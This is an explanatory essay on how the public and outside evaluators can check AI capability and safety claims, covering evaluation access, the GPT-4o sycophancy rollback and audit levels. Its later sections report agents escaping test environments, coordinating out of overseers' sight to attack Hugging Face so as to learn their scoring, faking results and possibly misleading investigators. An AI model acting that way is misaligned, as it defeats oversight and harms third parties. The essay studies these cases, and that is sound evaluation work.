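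A rate of 11% may be useful in this field. A drug developer who can test 50 candidates needs only one success to continue, so failures matter less than they would for an agent that books flights. However, the rate is for candidates that had already passed a screen by specialised models, and GPT-6.2's unscreened designs might do worse. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, but that was a separate study, so 19% may not be a fair benchmark.

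In a second experiment, the model rewrote the binding parts of existing antibodies and antibody-like proteins. This went much better, with 70% of 182 designs binding in one test and 66% of 272 in another, but the model started from molecules that already worked.

OpenAI's best result on a computer-scored design test came from its newest internal model, which hadn't produced the proteins that Onava tested for binding in the first experiment. That model met the test's requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A reader could easily credit the 43.7% and the laboratory results to the same model by mistake.

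Another laboratory that had the sequences could check whether the 35 proteins bind by repeating Onava's measurements, without using any OpenAI model. The laboratory would need further experiments to show that the proteins are safe, remain stable and do not bind to other targets. Most candidate drugs that fail do so at these later stages.

### A discovery that the companies won't describe

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) among others, the companies said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first. They did not name any algorithm, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always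 existed'* that they would not publish their methods.

The companies have a good reason to keep the attacks secret, because publishing them before banks and governments have switched to safer systems would help criminals more than it would help sceptics. But secrecy leaves the public with almost nothing to check. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove who authorised a payment. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that Bitcoin owners can't tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect it.

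Some indirect evidence supports the companies. They now plan to move to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which is expensive, and the NSA has urged others to hurry as well. Companies and agencies rarely go to this trouble over a finding they doubt. But the official warnings differed on how serious the threat is. On 2 December, the NSA wrote of a "significant threat", while the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

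Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This lends the claim some support, because the agency employs people who can judge such work and has no AI model to sell. But the agency got its information from a US briefing, so it did not discover the weakness independently, and the public doesn't know whether British experts reproduced the attack or studied the Americans' account of it. Its confirmation also doesn't cover how much of the work the models did.

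Because Anthropic published its other cryptography results that week, a panel of cryptographers could quickly judge their significance. The four papers, released on 30 November with machine-checked proofs, covered lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the new attack didn't break the US standards but would probably improve.

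Companies could offer more evidence without revealing the attack. If a weakness is practical enough to exploit, and not purely theoretical, an outside cryptographer could create a new key under the affected system and ask the company to break it. A correct answer would prove the company's ability, though the cryptographer would have to know which system was affected and keep it secret. A company can also publish a hash of its write-up, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents. When it later releases the document, anyone can confirm that the company had written it by the time it published the hash.

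### Models for approved users only

Restricted models fall between secret and public ones. Anthropic lets only approved organisations use Claude Mythos 5, so they are the only outsiders who can rerun its cybersecurity tests.

When a model writes an exploit in a test, the result can be easy to verify. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it, and an expert can run it against the faulty version on an isolated computer to see whether it works. But the developer should keep the exploit private until users have had time to install a fix, so the public can't verify it until then.

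A success rate can mislead even if every exploit works. Suppose a restricted model makes 100 attempts to break into a browser with ten known flaws. It succeeds 70 times, and 67 of those successes use the same two flaws. The 70% is a fair measure of how often the model breaks into that browser, but weak evidence about a browser without those two flaws, since only three attempts succeeded in any other way. If the testers remove the two flaws and run the test again, the rate might fall to a few per cent, or it might stay high because the model had been choosing the easiest flaws and could use the others when necessary. The first result doesn't show which would happen, so a company that reports both results gives readers a much better idea of how the model would do against other software.

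### What a correct answer leaves open

The Lean checks settled whether the Riemann proof is correct, but they couldn't show how much of it was Claude's work. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A customer without Alpöge's training might get much less from the same model.

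How much people helped is harder to judge for the elliptic-curve seeds. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an employee put the question to Claude without mentioning the joke-phrase theory, and that Claude needed less than 30 minutes. Valsorda's program confirms the answer but neither of these details. Ten people from Anthropic claimed the bounty, and one of them, Steve Weis, had already written a history of the seeds. OpenAI said that one prompt to one agent had been enough for most of its papers, but it published the prompts for only ten, according to Leech and colleagues.

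One correct answer, like one good demonstration, doesn't show how often a model succeeds. OpenAI reported the total number of attempts, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude would not show how many other famous problems it had tried and failed to solve, or what all those attempts cost.

A group of mathematicians who advise AI companies, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has asked labs to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Constantin reported that the group also wants labs to stop testing hard problems on private models, because this could create a "two-tier system" in which labs get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI answered in its announcement that testing internal models helps it build better tools for scientists, and that it was working to release the model responsibly.

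When a company does release such a model, outsiders will want to know whether it can do what the internal version did. The public o3, for example, used less computing power than the version OpenAI tested. Testing the released model on the published problems won't settle this, because the solutions may be in its training data by then. The company could instead pick at random some of the problems the internal version solved, keep those solutions private, and let outsiders give the problems to the released model.

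## What wide public access reveals and what it misses

Once a model is released to the public, anyone can try it on tasks that the developer didn't choose. These users run far more tests than any evaluation team could, and they often find faults that the team missed. But few of them keep records, and some misjudge how much the model helps them. Public access can also be dangerous if the model can help people break into computers or build weapons.

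### Why many users find what a small team misses

Suppose the AI travel agent from earlier sections books the wrong date once in every 10,000 trips. The pass@k formula works for failures as well as successes, so if the errors are independent, a team that tests 1,000 trips has only about a 10% chance of seeing a wrong date. Once customers have booked 100,000 trips, at least one of them has almost certainly had the problem.

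| Trips | Chance of at least one wrong date | Average number of wrong dates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs with probability p, testers need about 3/p uses, or 30,000 for a one-in-10,000 fault. Few teams have time for that before a launch. METR (2026), for example, had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks. Those tasks suited METR's purpose of judging how much the model could speed up AI research, but they were very unlikely to reveal a one-in-10,000 fault. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user made just one request a week, a fault that affects one request in ten million would occur about 50 times a week.

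Somebody also has to notice the fault and report it. If only one in 100 travellers with a wrong date complains in public, 100,000 trips produce an average of 0.1 complaints, and the chance of hearing about the problem falls back to about 10%. Ten million trips would produce an average of ten.

Users also bring a greater variety of tasks. Suppose one trip in 100 crosses the International Date Line, and the agent gets dates wrong on one in 100 of those trips and on no others. The overall failure rate is still one in 10,000, but a team that tests only European trips will never see a failure, however many it runs, while customers who fly from Auckland to Honolulu will. A tester who suspects the date line, however, needs only 300 trips across it for a 95% chance of catching the fault, compared with 30,000 trips chosen at random. The public is therefore best at finding faults that nobody thought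 to look for, while experts are much more efficient once they suspect a particular fault.

Some faults appear only in long conversations, so a test made up of single questions won't reveal them. In February 2023 Microsoft let people from a waiting list try a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. After a week it reported that conversations of 15 or more questions could lead the chatbot to respond in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended, and it soon limited conversations to five turns.

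Most users also have no stake in the result. A company's staff want the launch to go ahead, but a customer whose AI assistant booked a hotel for the wrong night has no reason to play down the mistake. The public includes fans, investors and employees of rival companies, but their biases point in different directions.

### From chosen testers to open weights

Companies often widen access in stages, a practice that OpenAI made well known with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, outside researchers had spent nine months studying the smaller versions.

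Today a company usually first gives a new model to testers it picks. It tends to choose people who like its products or whose work suits the model, and it can then quote the happiest of them, as OpenAI did with its early customers for GPT-5.2. Testers often accept an embargo, a promise to publish nothing before a set time, so the first detailed reviews all appear at launch and come from people the company chose. Everyone else needs days or weeks to form a view. Testers may also feel grateful for the access and hope for another invitation, so even an honest reviewer may leave out a complaint that seems minor or uncertain.

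Professional evaluators accept conditions too. METR tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of its summary. Anthropic could then edit the draft, and METR approved the final version, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed these terms, so readers can take them into account.

People who join a waiting list are keener and often more skilled than the average customer, even though the company doesn't pick them one by one. The company can let them in slowly and stop if something goes wrong.

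Anonymous previews prevent a company's brand, or gratitude towards it, from influencing users, because they don't know whose model they are trying. Arena tests unreleased models this way. OpenAI also offered an early version of GPT-4.1 through the service OpenRouter in April 2025 under the name Quasar Alpha. But the developer can quietly withdraw a model that does badly, and if it never reveals which model it was, outsiders can't compare the preview with the finished product.

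In a public preview, anyone can use a named model that the developer describes as unfinished, and can publish what they find. But the developer may keep changing the model, so a fault that a user reports in May could be gone by June, with a new one in its place.

Open weights give testers the most freedom. Anyone can download the model and keep an exact copy, so others can repeat a test on the same version years later. Outsiders could therefore show that the Llama 4 Maverick they had downloaded did worse than the version Meta had advertised. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back.

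### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and accidentally made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

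Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks", had doubts. Some said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy either. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts because the trial users had liked it.

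The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. They soon complained that ChatGPT had become fawning, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew it had a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, so users had noticed the change unprompted.

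The flattery was more common than a one-in-10,000 fault, so the trial users had almost certainly met it too. But an A/B test mostly records what people do and which answers they prefer, and the trial users preferred the flattering ones. A trial with 100 times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. After the launch, people could describe the problem in their own words and compare conversations with each other, which probably mattered more than how many of them there were. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks.

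OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. For some updates it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try the model first and give direct feedback. This could catch a problem like the one in April if the volunteers can write comments as well as give ratings, but they may be more forgiving than other customers.

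Later evidence suggests that public access is a weak check on flattery. In June 2025 the New York Times reported on people whose long conversations with chatbots had drawn them into delusions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often. Participants in its experiments rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use such a model again. GPT-4o's flattery was crude enough to annoy people, but a milder version might have brought OpenAI more praise than complaints.

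### Complaints without a denominator

Public posts about a failure don't show how often it happens. Suppose 50 people post that an AI travel agent booked the wrong date. If customers have booked 100,000 trips, that is one complaint per 2,000 trips, a worrying rate. If they have booked 50 million, it is one per million. The number of posts also depends on how funny or alarming the failure is, because strange failures spread widely online while ordinary successes don't. The developer has the records needed to work out the rate, but outsiders usually don't.

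Users also differ in skill and in the version and settings they use. One person gives the agent a page of instructions and pays for the highest reasoning effort, while another types six words into the free version. If the first praises the agent and the second calls it useless, both may be describing their experience accurately. Either report is much more useful to others if it includes the version, settings, exact request and number of attempts.

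A single report of a failure can be valuable even when nobody knows how often the failure occurs, as long as others can reproduce it. The report proves that the fault exists, just as one good demonstration proves that a model can do a task, and the developer can start work on a fix without knowing how many customers the fault has affected.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also be wrong about their own experience. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR of whether AI tools sped up programmers. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed,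 developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings, because these developers knew their projects very well and the projects had strict standards. The AI tools in the study are now long out of date. METR (2025) was much more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

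In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and they finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and probably understated the benefit. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't tell from its data by how much.

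Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard for their data. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

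Work records can show effects that users' impressions miss. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose without a matching rise in the firms' software output. With AI agents, reviewers took longer over each change and sent a larger share back for revision. A programmer at one of these firms could therefore correctly report writing code faster even if the firm gained less than this suggested.

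*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later METR pilot that let everyone use AI but randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back hard tasks. The pilot covers only one task and doesn't show how either group would have done without AI, but it is a much better way to compare two models than asking people which one feels faster.

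### The legal risk to independent testers

People who look for faults on purpose can find more than ordinary users, but AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Testers have to make such attempts to learn whether the safeguards work, and the company can close their accounts for it. In the US, testers also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers, and a copyright law against bypassing technical locks. Even a weak legal threat may deter a graduate student who can't afford a lawyer.

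A 2023 case shows why companies should want this work. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began printing passages from its training data, some of which included people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Soon afterwards, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was responding to the same request with a warning that it might violate the terms of use. The warning may have protected the people in the training data, but it also discouraged anyone from checking whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

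In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues propose that AI companies copy what software companies do for security researchers. Each company would run a programme for reporting many kinds of fault. A bounty that pays only for jailbreaks would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery. Each company would also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow set rules. Testers would fill in a standard form, which would supply much of the information that online complaints leave out. Because a jailbreak for one company's model often works on others, Longpre and colleagues also want a shared system for sending reports to every company that might be affected.

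Companies can reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Clear rules would help, for example by requiring testers to stop when they find private data and to give the company time to fix problems. A safe harbour also has limits, because a company can't promise that prosecutors or other people won't take action. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it is less clear whether testing for flattery or racial bias counts as security research. Safe harbours would still remove the most immediate risk for most testers, which is action by the company itself, and would place little burden on the company.

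### When public access is itself the danger

The main objection to public testing is that some models are too dangerous to release to everyone. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow. He also wanted a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model didn't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

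On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic, too, had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The six weeks in that headline refer to a separate decision to delay training the next model, which was not a response to any security incident, as Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

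Many attempts turn up rare failures, so wide access helps attackers find holes in the safeguards just as it helps honest users find faults. This supports Anthropic's caution. If a classifier misses one dangerous request in 10,000, a team that runs 1,000 tests will probably not see it fail. An attacker who sends 30,000 differently worded requests has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, if each has the same independent chance. The company can make this harder by banning accounts that keep triggering the classifier, but attackers can open new ones and share what works.

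Whether the public should do the testing therefore depends largely on how bad each failure would be. If the travel agent's developer limits it to 30,000 trips at first, it has a 95% chance of seeing the wrong-date fault, which would ruin about three holidays. If it opens the agent to everyone and a million trips go through before anyone reacts, about 100 travellers get the wrong date. Releasing the agent in stages is clearly better here, and the developer can apologise and pay refunds. But if each failure could help someone shut down a hospital's computers, even three would be too many, and the victims would be people who never agreed to take part in a test. Withdrawing the model, as OpenAI did within days with the flattering GPT-4o, would not undo an attack.

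Graded access is the better choice for dangerous abilities. Approved experts test the full model, the public gets a version with safeguards, and the company widens access as the safeguards improve. Anthropic already does much of this with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Johnson reports that it has also brought outside evaluators, including METR, into the company with "employee-like access".

A drawback of graded access is that evaluators depend on the companies that grant it. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust. In September,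 Amodei had conceded a similar point about Anthropic's own lengthy reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models on undefined national security grounds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. An order like this excludes both foreign attackers and foreign researchers who might find faults in the models.

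A model can also cause harm while it is kept from the public. Johnson notes that models from several companies had escaped from internal test environments that summer, and in some cases had hacked into real systems. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. A company that pauses a release for safety still has to manage a dangerous model, with far fewer people able to notice when something goes wrong.

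## Outside evaluation before release

Outside specialists who test a model before release can find a dangerous ability while the company can still fix it or hold the model back. But the company chooses the specialists, decides what they can see and for how long, and often has a say in what they publish. Readers therefore need to know the terms of an evaluation as well as its result.

### Who tests, and how

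OpenAI has used outside evaluators since GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams tested how well GPT-5 worked alone on long tasks, whether it deceived people or undermined oversight, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could hack. Four organisations do much of the best-known outside evaluation.

| Organisation | Type | What it mainly tests |
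|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | How long a task a model can complete alone; how much it speeds up AI research; whether monitoring would catch a misbehaving model |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation | Whether a model would secretly work against its developer, and whether anyone would notice |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and safeguards |
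| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government body | Abilities that matter for national security, such as hacking, and safeguards |

The two government bodies sometimes get more access than other outsiders. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both bodies several versions of their safeguards, along with design details and known weaknesses, to help them find flaws.

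An evaluator can review the developer's tests or rerun some of them. This shows whether the developer's evidence supports its claim, but it may miss dangers the developer never thought to test for. An evaluator can also use its own methods, as the outside teams did with GPT-5. This may reveal what the developer missed, but an evaluator unfamiliar with the model may underestimate its capabilities.

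### One evaluation from agreement to release

Suppose the developer of Alder, the imaginary model from earlier sections, plans to release Alder 2 in a month. The developer believes Alder 2 can't break into a company's network without an expert's help, and invites an outside evaluator to check.

The developer and the evaluator first agree on what will be tested, who pays, and who may publish what. *Frontier AI Auditing* says these contracts are one-offs whose terms are rarely public. Alder's developer could choose an evaluator known for mild reports, or limit the tests to well-defended office networks even though hospitals are easier to attack. An evaluator that depends on fees from AI companies also has a reason not to upset them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between AI companies and auditing jobs.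 It also recommends standard terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

Next, the developer supplies the model. The evaluator needs both the version that the public will get and one without safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack can look the same as one that can't. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3 received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. Even so, an evaluator usually has to take the developer's word for which version it is testing, and may never hear about a stronger version that only staff use.

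Evaluators often have very little time. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, half of the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong.

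Say Alder 2's evaluator has five days and spends four of them connecting the model to a simulated network. On the last day it runs 20 attacks, and all of them fail. At 95% confidence, this rules out only success rates above about 14%. If the true rate is 5%, a criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. More time would help, but the developer may keep changing Alder 2 in the meantime, so the results could apply to a version that nobody will use.

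The evaluator then drafts its findings, writing that all 20 attacks failed and that it had too little time to rule out a dangerous level of skill. The developer reads the draft before publication, which is useful because it can correct mistakes and remove details that would help attackers or competitors. But it can also press the evaluator to soften its statement that it had too little time.

An evaluator may hold back even when nobody pressures it to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows this unusually clearly. METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies couldn't veto the public report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to these removals. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out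 an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that worries about its relationships may be stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, even though leaving out a weak claim is often good practice.

Any of the four companies could also have left METR's project partway through without the public finding out. If companies leave when the findings look bad, the published reports will be too favourable on average, just as the best score among several private variants is too high.

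After the review, the results usually appear in the developer's system card. Alder's developer could report the 20 failed attacks and omit the warning about time. The evaluator can correct the record only if its contract allows it to publish its own report.

Finally, the developer decides whether to release Alder 2. The evaluator can't block the release. If three of the 20 attacks had succeeded and the evaluator reported this two days before the launch, the developer could delay, add a safeguard, or argue that the simulated network was too easy. The developer would find it harder to dismiss the result if it had stated in advance how many successful attacks would delay the release.

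### What deeper access can show

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which cover the model itself, information about it, and the time for testing.

At AL1, the evaluator sends requests to the model, reads its answers and written reasoning, and can switch off the filters around it. The evaluator gets only basic information about how the developer trained and tested the model. With this access, the evaluator of Alder 2 could conclude that the model failed at the attacks it tried, even without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 access enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

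AL2 also lets the evaluator see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and train the model further on the evaluator's own examples. Suppose an attack depends on one command, and Alder 2 has a one-in-1,000 chance of writing it. An evaluator that runs the attack 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing the command, but if it can see the probabilities, it may detect the one-in-1,000 chance directly. The evaluator could also train Alder 2 on examples of hacking. If the model still fails, the evaluator can be more confident that the model lacks the skill and isn't just hiding it.

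At AL3, the evaluator can examine and change the model's internal workings and read the developer's full test reports. The evaluator could look for internal signs that Alder 2 was failing on purpose, and check whether the developer had left out an inconvenient result. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed model with this much access.

Deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities, for example, may be able to work out parts of its design. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and having evaluators work on site. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could already offer AL2. They based the levels on public information, though, so some companies may be giving evaluators more access than outsiders know about.

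### How much a report can assure

An evaluator with excellent access to one model may still know little about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much readers can trust an audit's conclusions. The last column below shows how they apply to Alder's developer.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude |
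|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks; several versions of one system; a little internal information | Alder 2 failed our hacking tests, provided that the developer gave us the right version |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; some of the model's internals; company documents and staff interviews | The developer ran its hacking tests as described and followed its own release rules |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to models; freedom to examine any area of concern | The developer has good controls on all its models, including those that only staff use |
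| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks designed to detect deception | The developer isn't hiding a more dangerous model |

AAL-1 is about the best that current evaluations achieve. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends it for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. Audits at the lower two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in more auditing.

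The paper also warns that a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the company. Alder's developer might release a well-protected Alder 2 while its staff use an unprotected version with access to the company's own computers. A finding can also go out of date. If the developer gives Alder 2 a new tool a week after the test, the earlier result may no longer apply. The paper therefore recommends that each audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that it lapse when those conditions change.

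### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Evaluations sometimes lead to better safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined how often companies respond. It covered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classified 211 of the 1,120 separate findings in these reports as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a real hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

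Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They found none in 154 cases, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but had taken binding action in only one case.

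The 86% of serious findings with no documented response may include some that companies acted on. If an evaluator reports a way around Alder 2's safeguards and the developer quietly fixes it, the study records no response. Companies have good reasons to fix some holes quietly, since describing them could help attackers. The study also covers only published reports. Companies may act more often on findings that evaluators give them in private, or may use the privacy to hide them. The 25 documented responses also don't show what evaluators achieved, because some companies might have made the same changes anyway.

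The sample mixes evaluations from before and after release, so it can't show how often pre-release findings change a launch. The researchers also had to judge which responses were proportionate, and others might judge differently. One of them, Stephen Casper, also worked on both the access and the assurance levels and has publicly called for stronger oversight. Despite these limits, the study shows how little the public can learn about what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. A system card's mention of outside testing is poor evidence that the developer fixed the problems the testers found.

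### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let outsiders study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

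They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating on a message board the agents had set up. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this by testing a finished product, because finding it required the agents' records and private reasoning.

The investigation improved as OpenAI gave the investigators more access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected because they contained signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. To check whether anything important was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It concluded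 that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

OpenAI still controlled much of the process. It set the dates the investigation covered, and its safeguards and response to the incident were out of scope. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

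The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Concern about future cooperation affected its judgement during editing, as it had with its report earlier in the year, because METR didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its main claims.

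METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### Evaluators inside the company

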